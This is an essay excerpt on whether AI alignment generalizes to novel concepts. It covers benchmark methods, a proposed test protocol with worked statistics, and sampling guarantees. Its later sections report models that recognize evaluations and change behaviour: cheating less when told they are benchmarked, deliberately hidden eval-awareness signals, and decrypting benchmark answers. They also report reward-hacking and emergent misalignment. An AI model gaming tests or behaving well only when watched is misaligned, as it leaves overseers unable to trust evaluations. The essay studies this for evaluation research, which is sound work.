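*LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that alignment carries over less well than capability, at least across formats. It tested models on inputs whose form had changed but whose meaning had not, after fine-tuning or examples in the prompt had made the models competent at handling the new form. The models kept substantial competence but became worse at refusing harmful requests, resisting pressure to change a correct answer, and avoiding stereotypes.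 However, they were not fully competent in the new form, so some failures may have occurred because they didn't notice that a request was harmful.

GENIES also supports that view, because direct training on most of the new tasks brought accuracy close to 100%. The models usually had the ability or could easily acquire it, but training on other tasks didn't always bring it out. The Deep Value Benchmark is weaker support because its answer key is debatable and the models had trouble inferring the values.

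The beneficial-trait study is the best evidence for the opposing view. In it, rewarding good behaviour in health conversations reduced cheating in code, which would be hard to explain if the model had learned only isolated rules. Emergent misalignment also suggests that something broader than the task connects behaviours, but it depends on format and distance, which makes a single, stable character less plausible. Different models arrange values similarly, and they may have learned this arrangement from human text, but a model can represent values accurately without acting on them.

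The midtraining result is evidence against the simplest version of the opposing view, that a model becomes good by reading about good AIs. It is weaker evidence against the version in which post-training selects a character, because the study did not include safety training.

Aligned behaviour can carry over surprisingly far when training rewards it, but models often stay capable after changes that make them less aligned. These findings are compatible, but neither shows what happens when a situation requires a new concept. The argument about error correction may matter most in that case, because the model has no examples yet from which to learn which extension of its values people would accept.

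### What was new in each experiment

The table lists what changed between training and testing. For the Deep Value Benchmark, "training" means the examples in the prompt. A dash means the experiment didn't focus on that kind of change.

| Experiment | New examples | New domains | New formats | New combinations | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining on stories about AIs | Questions close to the stories | Chats on other topics | Agent tasks | – | – |
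| Rewarding good traits | Unused conversations about the same traits | From health to coding, and from other fields to health | Tool use | – | – |
| Fixes found by AI agents | Held-out benchmarks for the same failure | – | Longer conversations | – | – |
| Emergent misalignment | – | Ordinary prompts after narrow harmful training | Advice rewritten as code, and the reverse | – | – |
| Training on one of 49 values | New scenarios | Values that training didn't target | – | Conflicts between values | – |
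| Deep Value Benchmark | – | – | – | A value with the opposite style | – |
| Training that fits two policies | – | – | – | A familiar instruction with a new setting | – |
| Inputs in a changed form | – | – | Same meaning, different form | – | – |
| GENIES | Harder problems of the same kind | From programming to history | Spanish, or words separated by commas | Instructions with a reward for disobeying | Altered Python and redefined words |

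GENIES has the only entry in the last column, and it is borderline. After training on ordinary Python, LLaMA-30B had an elicitation of 96% on problems in an altered version of the language. The syntax was unfamiliar, but the better response was still the one that followed the instruction. Someone who read an explanation of the syntax could identify that response without drawing any new distinction about what counts as following an instruction. The entry therefore doesn't meet the working definition of conceptual novelty, which leaves the last column empty. No model in these experiments faced a case like the shared implant, where people would need a new concept to decide what good behaviour is.

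## How could evaluators build tests that contain new concepts?

Alignment tests rarely contain new concepts, partly because their designers need answers that people accept. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and concluded that the evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. Such tests favour familiar concepts, because people seldom agree about something like the shared memory implant before they have had time to argue about it.

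To test a model on a new concept, evaluators can delete a concept from the model's training data, use a model trained only on text that predates the concept, or invent one. They can present an invented concept through a made-up world, a definition in the prompt, or a science fiction story.

### Deleting a concept from the training data

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small networks on 10,000 arithmetic problems, such as 4+9−8+8=13, none of which contained the number zero or had it as the answer. The digit 0 could still appear at the end of an answer such as 10. They had first trained some of the networks on web text with the mathematical symbols removed.

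Without examples of zero in training, none of the networks learned to handle problems such as 3−3 or 2+6+0. When just 64 of the training problems contained a zero, a network pretrained on text solved over 60% of the test problems with zeros, and with 1,024 it solved over 90%. Networks that weren't pretrained on text needed about twice as many examples with zeros to do equally well.

The networks probably failed on zero partly because it is at the end of the range of digits. When Zeng and colleagues left out each of the other digits in turn, nine was also among the hardest and digits in the middle were easier, though nine is hardly a deeper concept than five. The middle digits had more neighbours with similar representations, so the networks may have been able to interpolate between known digits but not extrapolate past them. An evaluator who removed only zero might have blamed the whole failure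 on a missing concept.

Deleting the examples of a concept also leaves behind other text that helps to teach it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on games in which nobody was ever in check (when a player's king is under attack and must be rescued immediately). At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move the player actually made above all other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for normally trained models, so they were nearly as good at choosing between ways to escape. But a related model, whose training skipped only the replies to check, gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normal model.

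When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training, the models learned to respond to check with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needs, or up to 7.5% counting a short warm-up. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an arbitrary rule that was equally hard for untrained models. The models were apparently already partway to learning the real rule, and this head start grew as they improved at the rest of the game. A concept deleted from a strong model's training data may therefore not be very new to it.

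Filters can also remove too little or too much. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that deleting the text that supported particular facts lowered models' accuracy on those facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which used a very small model, warns that filtering can eliminate a rare rule without deleting any examples of it. The method is also expensive because every filtered model needs its own pretraining run. Zeng and colleagues' filter discarded more than half of the documents.

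### Asking a model from the past

A vintage model such as Talkie, which learned from text written before 1931, lacks many later concepts without anyone having to filter them out of its training data. An evaluator could train such a model on the ethics of its time and then ask it about moral questions that arose later.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this idea, *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on each century's text, producing 18 historical models. In one of their challenges, an AI system receives the preferences of one century after another, and its score depends on how close its values come to those of later centuries. They compared retraining the system on each century's preferences with extrapolating the trend into the future. Under one common training method, the best simple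 retraining scored 31.7 and the best extrapolation 31.3. Under another, extrapolation scored higher, at 29.5 against 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

ProgressGym doesn't test new concepts, for two reasons. Llama 3's pretraining data included modern text, so modern concepts weren't new to it when the researchers fine-tuned it on medieval books. The researchers also measured values on the same 19 dimensions in every century, so moral change could only appear as different scores on those dimensions, which is closer to concept shift.

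A true vintage model avoids the problem with Llama 3. *Time Machine Experiments* compared Talkie with GPT-5.5 on twelve contested moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paying job when her husband can support her. The two models took opposite sides on ten of them. But the paper used only questions that would have made sense before 1930. To test new concepts, an evaluator would have to ask about something that would not have made sense then, such as brain death.

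It would also be unfair to call Talkie misaligned for expressing the views of 1930, since nobody trained it to express others. A better test would train Talkie on a principle people still accept, such as releasing records only with consent, then check whether it applies that principle to a concept absent from its training data. Talkie's modern twin would be a better comparison than GPT-5.5, which differs from Talkie in size and training method as well as training data.

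A model can misinterpret even a simple question. Talkie took "for a woman to end a pregnancy" to mean giving birth, until the researchers added the word "deliberately". Without a comprehension check, its answer to the original wording would have looked like a surprising moral view.

### Invented worlds and their inhabitants

The Albert benchmark showed that current models can learn some of the laws of an invented world by experiment. For an alignment test, the world also needs inhabitants whom the model could treat well or badly. *MORU*, a benchmark of 201 scenarios in three languages, includes 34 questions about a researcher who has discovered organisms in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion* describes the aim as finding out whether compassion is a general value in a model or mostly extends to beings similar to those in its training data.

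Unfamiliar organisms on Europa may still raise a familiar moral question. People already argue about whether shrimps and insects can suffer, and a model can apply those arguments to Europa. An invented world is more likely to require a new concept if its inhabitants break an assumption built into our moral vocabulary. For example, they might merge every night and separate into different individuals in the morning. If one of them made a promise yesterday, "the one who promised" no longer refers to anybody.

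A language model can produce hundreds of such worlds quickly, but ARIA, which built Albert, worries that worlds made with the help of models might unfairly favour the models. In an alignment test, a model might invent only beings that its own moral concepts already cover.

### Teaching a concept in the prompt

The easiest method is to define the concept in the prompt. This works with the strongest models and needs no training, but many invented items are new only in name. For example, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) used GPT-4 to make up entities such as universities, then paired them at random with real ones to create new facts. An invented university is a new example of a familiar concept.

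*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) builds fictional concepts from the relations that define real ones, such as what a dog can do, and controls these relations so that the new concepts aren't real ones under other names. Such a concept may still be a recombination, because someone who knows the old relations can describe it completely.

Evaluators can also teach a model a concept through examples alone. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent this word until the model's answers fit the examples. Since nothing else in the model changes, the new word probably triggers something the model could already do.

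A model may also keep its old idea of a word after reading a new definition. *KoAGE* (2026) tested language models on new Korean words and found that a model's earlier analysis of a familiar word persisted even when the model was given the correct definition. If the prompt calls the implant's log a "medical record", the hospital assistant may keep treating it as an ordinary medical record despite the definition. The evaluator could run the test both with that name and with an invented one.

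### Science fiction

Science fiction authors have invented strange situations for machines for over a century. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall moments from 824 works when an AI or robot made an important decision. The model described each situation in general terms, without the characters' names, and added better and worse alternatives to the original decision. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

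Three human raters labelled only a small part of this collection, marking 264 answers to 51 questions as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The questions came from six works, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, then judged the answers, sometimes with a "constitution" (a list of rules) in its prompt. The main results cover the 189 answers on which the raters fully agreed.

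| Source of the judgement or decision | Agreement with the raters |
|---|---|
| AIs and robots in the stories | 21.2% |
| Random guessing | 52.4% |
| Gemini without a constitution | 79.4% |
| Gemini with the best constitution | 95.8% |
| Gemini told to swap good and bad, without a constitution | 23.3% |
| Gemini told to swap good and bad, with the most resilient constitution | 92.3% |

The improvement from 79.4% to 95.8% is partly due to an easier question. Gemini had to say whether an answer violated the rules when it had a constitution, and whether the answer was desirable when it didn't. In both cases it judged answers somebody else had written rather than choosing what to do itself.

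Most of the published examples use familiar concepts. In one, based on *2001*, a spacecraft's computer has killed one crew member, and the other is asking to come back inside. Although the setting is exotic, no new concept is needed to see that the computer should open the door. Sermanet and colleagues had a model classify why the machines in these stories make bad decisions. The most common reasons were misread instructions, utilitarian calculation and conflicting goals, which also cause problems in stories without machines.

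The way the benchmark was built makes it even less likely to contain new concepts. A language model wrote the questions using what it had learned about the stories in training, and Sermanet and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether the results extend to novel scenarios. Scoring only the answers that all the raters agreed on also removed those most likely to involve an open question.

Some stories describe cases where a moral category no longer applies clearly. If a teleporter makes two copies of someone who signed a contract, it is unclear who has to honour the contract. But philosophers have discussed such cases for decades, and current models were presumably trained on those discussions, so an evaluator would need to commission a new story and keep it private.

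### Choosing a source

| Source | Is the concept new to the model? | Can it test the strongest models? | Where does the answer key come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted training data | Partly, since other text may help to teach it | Only with a new pretraining run | Existing human judgement |
| Vintage model | Mostly, apart from leaks | No | Existing judgement, though not that of the model's own time |
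| Invented world | The facts are, but the moral concepts may not be | Yes | The designer for the facts, a panel for the ethics |
| Concept taught in the prompt | Only if it resists paraphrase | Yes | A panel |
| Science fiction | Usually not | Yes | Raters, where they agree |

The most practical way to test a current hospital assistant is to teach it a new concept in the prompt, such as the shared implant. If the assistant fails, the evaluator then has to rule out other explanations, like a harder question or a longer text. The protocol below combines methods from several fields, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

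| Step | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| 1. List the concepts covered in training | Yes, for artificial languages such as SCAN, but apparently not for alignment training |
| 2. Build a concept and show that it resists paraphrase | Researchers have built fictional concepts, but the paraphrase test is a proposal |
| 3. Check comprehension separately | Yes, in several forms |
| 4. Match each new case with a familiar one | Yes, for reading and chess, but apparently not for new moral concepts |
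| 5. Fix the answer key with a panel and allow "unsettled" | Experts have written scoring criteria, but scoring "unsettled" this way is a proposal |
| 6. Measure distance in representation space | Yes, to predict harmful behaviour, but its use as a control here is a proposal |
| 7. Compare failure rates among understood cases | The statistics are standard, but this comparison is a proposal |

### Showing that the implant is new

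The evaluator starts by listing the concepts and rules in the hospital's training examples, such as "patient", "record", "consent", "proxy" and "release a record only if the patient consents". Nobody can make such a list for all of the base model's pretraining text, but the evaluator can search whatever part is available for debates about shared memories.

Next, ten people who haven't worked on the test try to restate the implant case using only the listed concepts, and say what the hospital should do. If they all reach the same decision, the case was probably a recombination of those concepts. If some write "a record of the patient who signed" and would release it, while others write "a record of the patient who objected" and would refuse, the listed concepts don't settle the case.

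Disagreement might only mean that a rule is missing, as when two proxies contradict each other. So the ten people also try to write a rule for the implant in the old vocabulary, and the evaluator applies each proposed rule to 50 ordinary requests with known answers. For example, the rule "Everyone in the record must agree" would fail because it would block the release of family histories. If no proposed rule settles the implant case without changing any of the 50 known answers, the evaluator has some evidence that the case needs a new distinction, though an eleventh person might still find a rule that works.

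### Checking that the assistant understands

Evaluators run the comprehension check in a separate conversation, so that their questions don't give the assistant hints before it acts. For the implant, they could ask whether the hospital can print only one wearer's memories, or what happens to the other wearer's memories if someone deletes the log. They shouldn't mention consent, because the test measures whether the assistant notices the problem by itself.

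Tests need to check whether a model has learned what a phrase means, as well as whether it uses the phrase correctly. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that small models trained on a human-scale amount of text were sensitive to the grammar of "let alone", as in "he can't walk, let alone run". But they scored only 4.9% on a test of what the phrase means, while GPT-4.1 scored 94.0%.

The questions also need to cover different parts of the concept. Marosi and Antal trained a chess model on replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. Its probability of a legal reply rose from 0.57 to 0.90 for knight checks, but fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35, for checks where blocking was the only legal reply.

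Suppose there are six questions with four options each, and the assistant counts as understanding the case if it gets at least five right. The chance of passing by guessing is

$$6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^5 \times \tfrac{3}{4} + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^6 = \tfrac{19}{4096} \approx 0.5\%.$$

### Finding a familiar twin for each case

Each new case needs a matching case that is equally long, difficult and serious but can be handled with the old concepts. *MemoReason* (2026) explains that some earlier benchmarks compared how well models read fictional and factual documents but used different questions for each, so a lower score on the fictional documents could mean only that their questions were harder.

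For the implant, one sentence is enough to make the difference:

| Version | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Both | Ana and Ben share an implant that stores their memories in one log. Ana signs a release for the log, and Ben objects. |
| Familiar | The log labels each entry with the name of the person whose memory it is. |
| New | The log contains no information about whose memory each entry is. |

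The hospital can treat the log as two ordinary records and release only Ana's if the log has labels, but not if it lacks them. Both versions contain the same odd implant, signature and objection, so the implant's strangeness can't explain a difference between them.

The versions may still differ in difficulty. The evaluator could check by timing people on both, or by asking the assistant factual questions about each. Combination leakage could also make the familiar version easier, since the model may have read about files that mix two people's data.

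### Fixing the answers before the test

A panel of twelve people, including patients, nurses and a hospital lawyer, judges possible responses before any model takes the test. *MoReBench* is a precedent, with 1,000 moral scenarios and over 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid. It allows more than one defensible conclusion.

The panel marks each type of response as acceptable, unacceptable or unsettled. A response counts as a failure only if at least ten members call it unacceptable. The panel would probably agree that the assistant shouldn't send the unlabelled log to Ana's employer, and that telling the hospital about the disagreement is fine. Members might split over whether Ana may read the log alone, so that response would be unsettled.

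The test must also let the assistant say that a case is unsettled. In 94 of 300 trials in *Time Machine Experiments*, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a position, so the researchers restricted it to two verdicts. That made sense for their experiment, but in an alignment test the same restriction could rule out the best response.

On the familiar version, asking the hospital what to do counts as a failure, because the consent rule already gives the answer.

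### Measuring distance

The evaluator then measures how far each case is from the hospital's ordinary requests in the assistant's representation space. If the unlabelled logs are much farther away than the labelled ones, the assistant may fail on them because they are unusual in some other way. In that case, the evaluator can compare only pairs with similar distances.

The new insulin pump's log is a useful extra control because it is unfamiliar but needs no new concept. If the assistant fails on the pump's log as often as on the unlabelled implant, unfamiliarity explains the failures better than the missing concept does. A small distance, though, doesn't show that a case needs no new concept.

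### Comparing the failure rates

Suppose the evaluator writes 200 pairs of implant cases, varying who asks for the log, why they want it and what paperwork they have. These invented counts show how often the assistant fails:

| Version | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (labelled log) | 19 failures in 190 cases (10%) | 6 failures in 10 cases (60%) |
| New (unlabelled log) | 33 failures in 150 cases (22%) | 30 failures in 50 cases (60%) |

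Overall, the assistant fails on 12.5% of the familiar cases and 31.5% of the new ones, a difference of 19 percentage points. Much of this comes from misunderstanding, since the assistant misunderstood five times as many of the new cases. Among the cases it understood, the alignment gap is $22 - 10 = 12$ points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{150} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{190}} = 0.040,$$

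so the 95% confidence interval is $12 \pm 1.96 \times 4.0$ points, or about 4 to 20 points.

The 150 new cases that the assistant understood may be easier than the other 50. To correct for this, the evaluator can use only pairs in which it understood both versions. Say there are 144 of these. In 27 the assistant fails only on the new version, and in 10 only on the familiar one. The gap is then $(27-10)/144 = 11.8$ points, with a standard error of

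$$\frac{\sqrt{27 + 10 - (27-10)^2/144}}{144} = 0.041.$$

The interval is again about 4 to 20 points, so in this example selection made little difference.

How the evaluator treats unsettled responses matters more. Suppose that 12 of the assistant's responses to the 150 understood new cases were ones the panel had marked as unsettled, and that none of its responses to the familiar cases were. The 12-point gap doesn't count them as failures. Counting them would raise the failure rate on the new cases to $45/150 = 30\%$ and the gap to 20 points. The evaluator should report both gaps.

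The gap is also hard to interpret without the two failure rates behind it. The form-checking assistant would release the whole log in both versions, so it would fail every case and have a gap of zero. An assistant that always asked the hospital would fail every familiar case and pass every new one, so its gap would be −100 points.

All 200 pairs concern the same implant, so the interval of 4 to 20 points applies only to implant cases like these. To learn about new concepts in general, the evaluator needs to test many concepts. Suppose the same counts came from 20 concepts with 10 pairs each. An assistant that mishandles one case about a concept will probably mishandle others about it, so results on the same concept are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (10-1) \times 0.2 = 2.8$. The interval then runs from about −1 to 25 points, and the evaluator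 can no longer rule out a gap of zero.

With 100 concepts and two pairs for each, the factor would be only 1.2 and the interval about 3 to 21 points. But each concept would have to pass the paraphrase test, and inventing 100 concepts is much harder than writing 200 stories about one implant.

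## What would passing such a test show?

Suppose the hospital assistant does well on 60 invented concepts, each as strange as the shared memory implant. The hospital will probably never encounter any of them. It wants to know how the assistant will handle an untested concept that does come up in its work. The test result helps predict this only if the 60 concepts are a fair sample of the ones that will matter.

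### Treating requirements as a sample

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work out what such a sample can prove. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which relates a system's performance on sampled examples to its performance on others from the same source. The older theory has one measure of error and one source of examples. Aligned-PAC has a whole population of requirements, each of which is a triple $(\ell, \mathcal{D}, \tau)$. The loss $\ell$ scores behaviour in a situation, here from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of situations that the requirement covers, and $\tau$ is the highest average loss that counts as acceptable. The hospital might have these two:

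| Requirement | The loss is 1 if the assistant | Situations | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect records | releases the record | Requests without valid consent | 0.01 |
| Help patients | refuses | Requests with valid consent | 0.05 |

An assistant that releases 3% of the records it should withhold violates the first requirement, however helpful it is otherwise. Exceeding a requirement earns no extra credit, so it can't make up for failing another.

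Let $r_t(h)$ be the average loss of system $h$ on requirement $t$. Its risk on a collection of requirements $\mathcal{Q}$ is the average squared amount by which it exceeds the thresholds:

$$R(h;\mathcal{Q}) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{Q}}\left[\max(0,\; r_t(h) - \tau_t)^2\right].$$

The mis-alignment gap is the risk on the whole population $\mathcal{T}$ minus the risk on the training requirements $\mathcal{T}_{tr}$:

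$$G(h) = R(h;\mathcal{T}) - R(h;\mathcal{T}_{tr}).$$

A large gap means success in training overstates how well the system does in general. A system can have no gap and still fail, by violating old and new requirements equally badly.

To estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw $N$ fresh requirements and test $k$ examples of each, where $N$ and $k$ are the smallest whole numbers with

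$$N \ge \frac{8}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad k \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

The evaluator also needs $Nk$ new examples from the training requirements. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, $N = 8\ln(80)/0.01$, which rounds up to 3,506 fresh requirements, with 10 examples each. That makes 35,060 examples from the fresh requirements and another 35,060 from the training requirements, or 70,120 in all. These numbers hold for any model, regardless of its size and training, provided nobody changes it after the evaluation begins.

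But an error of 0.1 is looser than it sounds. An assistant that fails 35% of the time on every fresh requirement, where 5% is acceptable, has a risk of only $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The evaluator could estimate its gap as zero and still be within the permitted error. Tightening the error quickly becomes expensive:

| Permitted error | Fresh requirements | Examples of each | Examples in all |
|---|---|---|---|
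| 0.1 | 3,506 | 10 | 70,120 |
| 0.05 | 14,023 | 20 | 560,920 |
| 0.01 | 350,563 | 100 | 70,112,600 |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe an estimator for which the total number of examples needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon^3$, and prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. With the constants in their proof, however, it would need about 4 million examples for an error of 0.1, and it would need fewer examples than the $1/\epsilon^3$ method only for errors below about 0.0015.

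The pass/fail certificate is much more practical. The evaluator draws $\lceil 2\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon \rceil$ requirements, tests $\lceil \ln 2/(2\gamma^2) \rceil$ examples of each, and accepts the system only if it meets every threshold. With $\epsilon = \gamma = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, this takes 60 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 2,100 examples. A system whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of the population of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. A good system can also fail by chance, especially if its true loss is close to a threshold.

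### Where the guarantee comes from

Testing sixty concepts is feasible but laborious. However, the mathematical guarantees hold only if the evaluator draws the test requirements from the same population as the requirements that will matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution, and they leave open how to choose it.

If the people who write the hospital's requirements have only seen records with one patient, no number of draws from the requirements they would write will include a shared record. If shared records instead account for one requirement in 10,000, 3,506 draws have only a 30% chance of including one, and failing it completely would raise the estimated risk by less than 0.0003. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* points out that for a trait like safety, a few severe deviations can matter more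 than the average.

The evaluator can give rare requirements more weight, for example by making shared records a tenth of the population no matter how rarely they occur. The framework allows this, but the evaluator must first have thought of shared records.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a similar point by adapting Goodman's "grue". It calls a response "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, training on safe responses is also training on saferous ones. Likewise, if it holds throughout testing, a test for safe responses is also a test for saferous ones. The form-checking assistant's responses are saferous because they are safe while every record belongs to one patient and dangerous otherwise.

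### Concepts that nobody has formed

In 2006, the philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford raised a related problem for scientific theories, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they can think of, which is a poor reason if nobody has thought of the best rival. Stanford argues that this problem has come up repeatedly. Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin didn't seriously consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

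Evaluators can sample only from concepts people already have and those they can invent for the test. A panel in 1930 that tried to invent hard cases about medical privacy might have thought of stolen files and indiscreet nurses. It is unlikely to have thought of a DNA database in which one person's sample reveals something about a cousin who never gave one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose missing requirements, but they worry that it might have the same blind spots as the system being tested.

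Nobody can sample future concepts, but researchers can sample past conceptual changes, such as the introduction of brain death, and test models trained only on text from before each change. If past changes are a fair sample of future ones, a model's failure rate on them is an estimate of its failure rate on future ones. Stanford also relies on history in this way when he argues that, because past scientists failed to imagine alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

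Stanford assumes only that people will go on missing some alternatives, but the evaluator has to assume that future changes will be about as hard for a model as past ones were. There are reasons to doubt this. The changes we can list are the ones that people eventually understood well enough to name. Future changes may come from AI research, and they could arrive faster and lie further from anything people find natural. Also, only vintage models can take the historical test, so a pass would be evidence about a way of training models, not about the assistant the hospital uses. I'd still prefer a record of passes to no record, but I wouldn't put a 95% confidence level on it.

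### When a strange case looks like a test

Even a fair sample misleads if the assistant behaves well only because it recognizes the test, and a log from a device that doesn't exist yet is a strong hint that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

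That measures what models can do when someone asks. It is harder to establish whether they notice tests unprompted, because they may not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but its spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from the model's activations with three families of methods, and none worked reliably, although the model was relying on conspicuous cues.

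Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three "exotic scenarios", which tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. It explained that the model often said it was being tested, and that the company doesn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). More realistic detail may not solve this. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that whether open-weight models recognised a test depended on how plausible the task was, rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Authentic letterheads would then help little in the implant case if the assistant finds it implausible that anyone would ask for such a log.

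The evidence on whether recognising a test changes models' behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas the usual worry is that models do better in tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured did, with true and false descriptions moving the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

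A newer model may be more sensitive to being told it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which might explain why the result differs from Hsu and Arnesen's. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company doesn't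 say how much the choices changed or in which direction.

Pairing each new case with a familiar version helps a little, since both contain the odd implant and should look equally like a test. But recognizing the test may only help the assistant on the unlabelled log, where an assistant that guesses "this is about privacy" can work out which answer the evaluator wants. The gap in results between the two versions would then shrink and hide the weakness.

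The first real logs might also look like tests, which would keep the assistant on its best behaviour for perhaps a week. Once implants are on sale, the logs will arrive with ordinary serial numbers and insurance codes, and nothing about them will seem staged.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes the opposite approach. It replays the openings of recent real conversations, with personal details removed, to see how a new model continues them. These should be hard for the model to recognize as tests, but they contain only what people have already asked about, so they could not include a shared log until a hospital had received one.

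### Tests that expire

A test of a new concept stops working once the concept gets into training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how this happens to BrowseComp, an ordinary benchmark that asks models to find obscure facts on the web. The benchmark's answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, so encrypting a test doesn't fully protect it.

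A conceptual test can be contaminated even if its answers never leak. A model trained on a lively online argument about who owns a shared memory, for example, would already have the distinctions that the test was supposed to require. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows how easily this could happen. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its test questions from published blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and a textbook, all of which later models can be trained on.

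A test can also stop being valid even if nobody publishes it. If the developer sees the failures, retrains the assistant and runs the same 60 concepts again, the certificate no longer applies, because it holds only for a model that nobody adjusted in response to the test. Each round of improvement needs a new set of 60 concepts, so ten rounds would take 600. Keeping the concepts secret slows leaks, but then outsiders can't check whether the concepts were really new or whether the panel's answers were sensible.

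An assistant that has trained on the implant will probably handle it better, which is good for patients. But its performance on the implant is no longer evidence of how it will handle the next concept.

### Asking instead of answering

Perhaps the assistant doesn't need the right answer to every new case, as long as it notices when it lacks one. A research agenda from 2026 makes this its main aim. It treats many safety failures as bad generalization and argues that some are unavoidable, because training data can be compatible with several answers. For example, a robot that has always made coffee on an empty counter has learned nothing about whether it may knock over a vase. The agenda therefore covers how an agent can detect that a situation is unfamiliar and what it should do then, such as asking for help or falling back on a safe action.

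This target avoids much of the answer-key problem, and some evidence suggests that agents can be more cautious with little loss of helpfulness. When researchers told language-model agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences, safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. An agent that can consult a mentor can also provably approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even where some mistakes are irreversible.

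The weak point is noticing that an input is unfamiliar. When researchers let CoinRun agents ask for help, sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did worse than a simple rule that had the agent ask after a long time on a level without solving it. That rule suits an agent that gets stuck, but it wouldn't help the form-checker, which would release the implant's log in seconds.

An assistant can also ask too much. If $p$ is the probability that its planned action is wrong, $L$ the harm this would do and $c$ the cost of a question, it should ask when

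$$pL > c.$$

Suppose a question takes five minutes of staff time and a wrongful release is as bad as losing 5,000 minutes. The assistant should then ask whenever $p$ is above 0.1%, which requires it to estimate small probabilities accurately. After pretraining, language models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are fairly well calibrated. Post-training spoils this calibration, although answers with higher probabilities are still more likely to be right.

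New concepts are also rare, so most questions will be unnecessary. If one request in 10,000 involves a new concept and the assistant also asks about 1% of the rest, the staff will get about 100 unnecessary questions for every important one. At five minutes each, those take more than eight hours to answer. The larger danger is that the staff start clicking "approve" without reading, and approve the shared log along with everything else. The agenda concedes that a misaligned system could also choose not to ask. It proposes caution as a trait to train into a system, not as a way to catch one that is already working against its users.

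### Broadening the training

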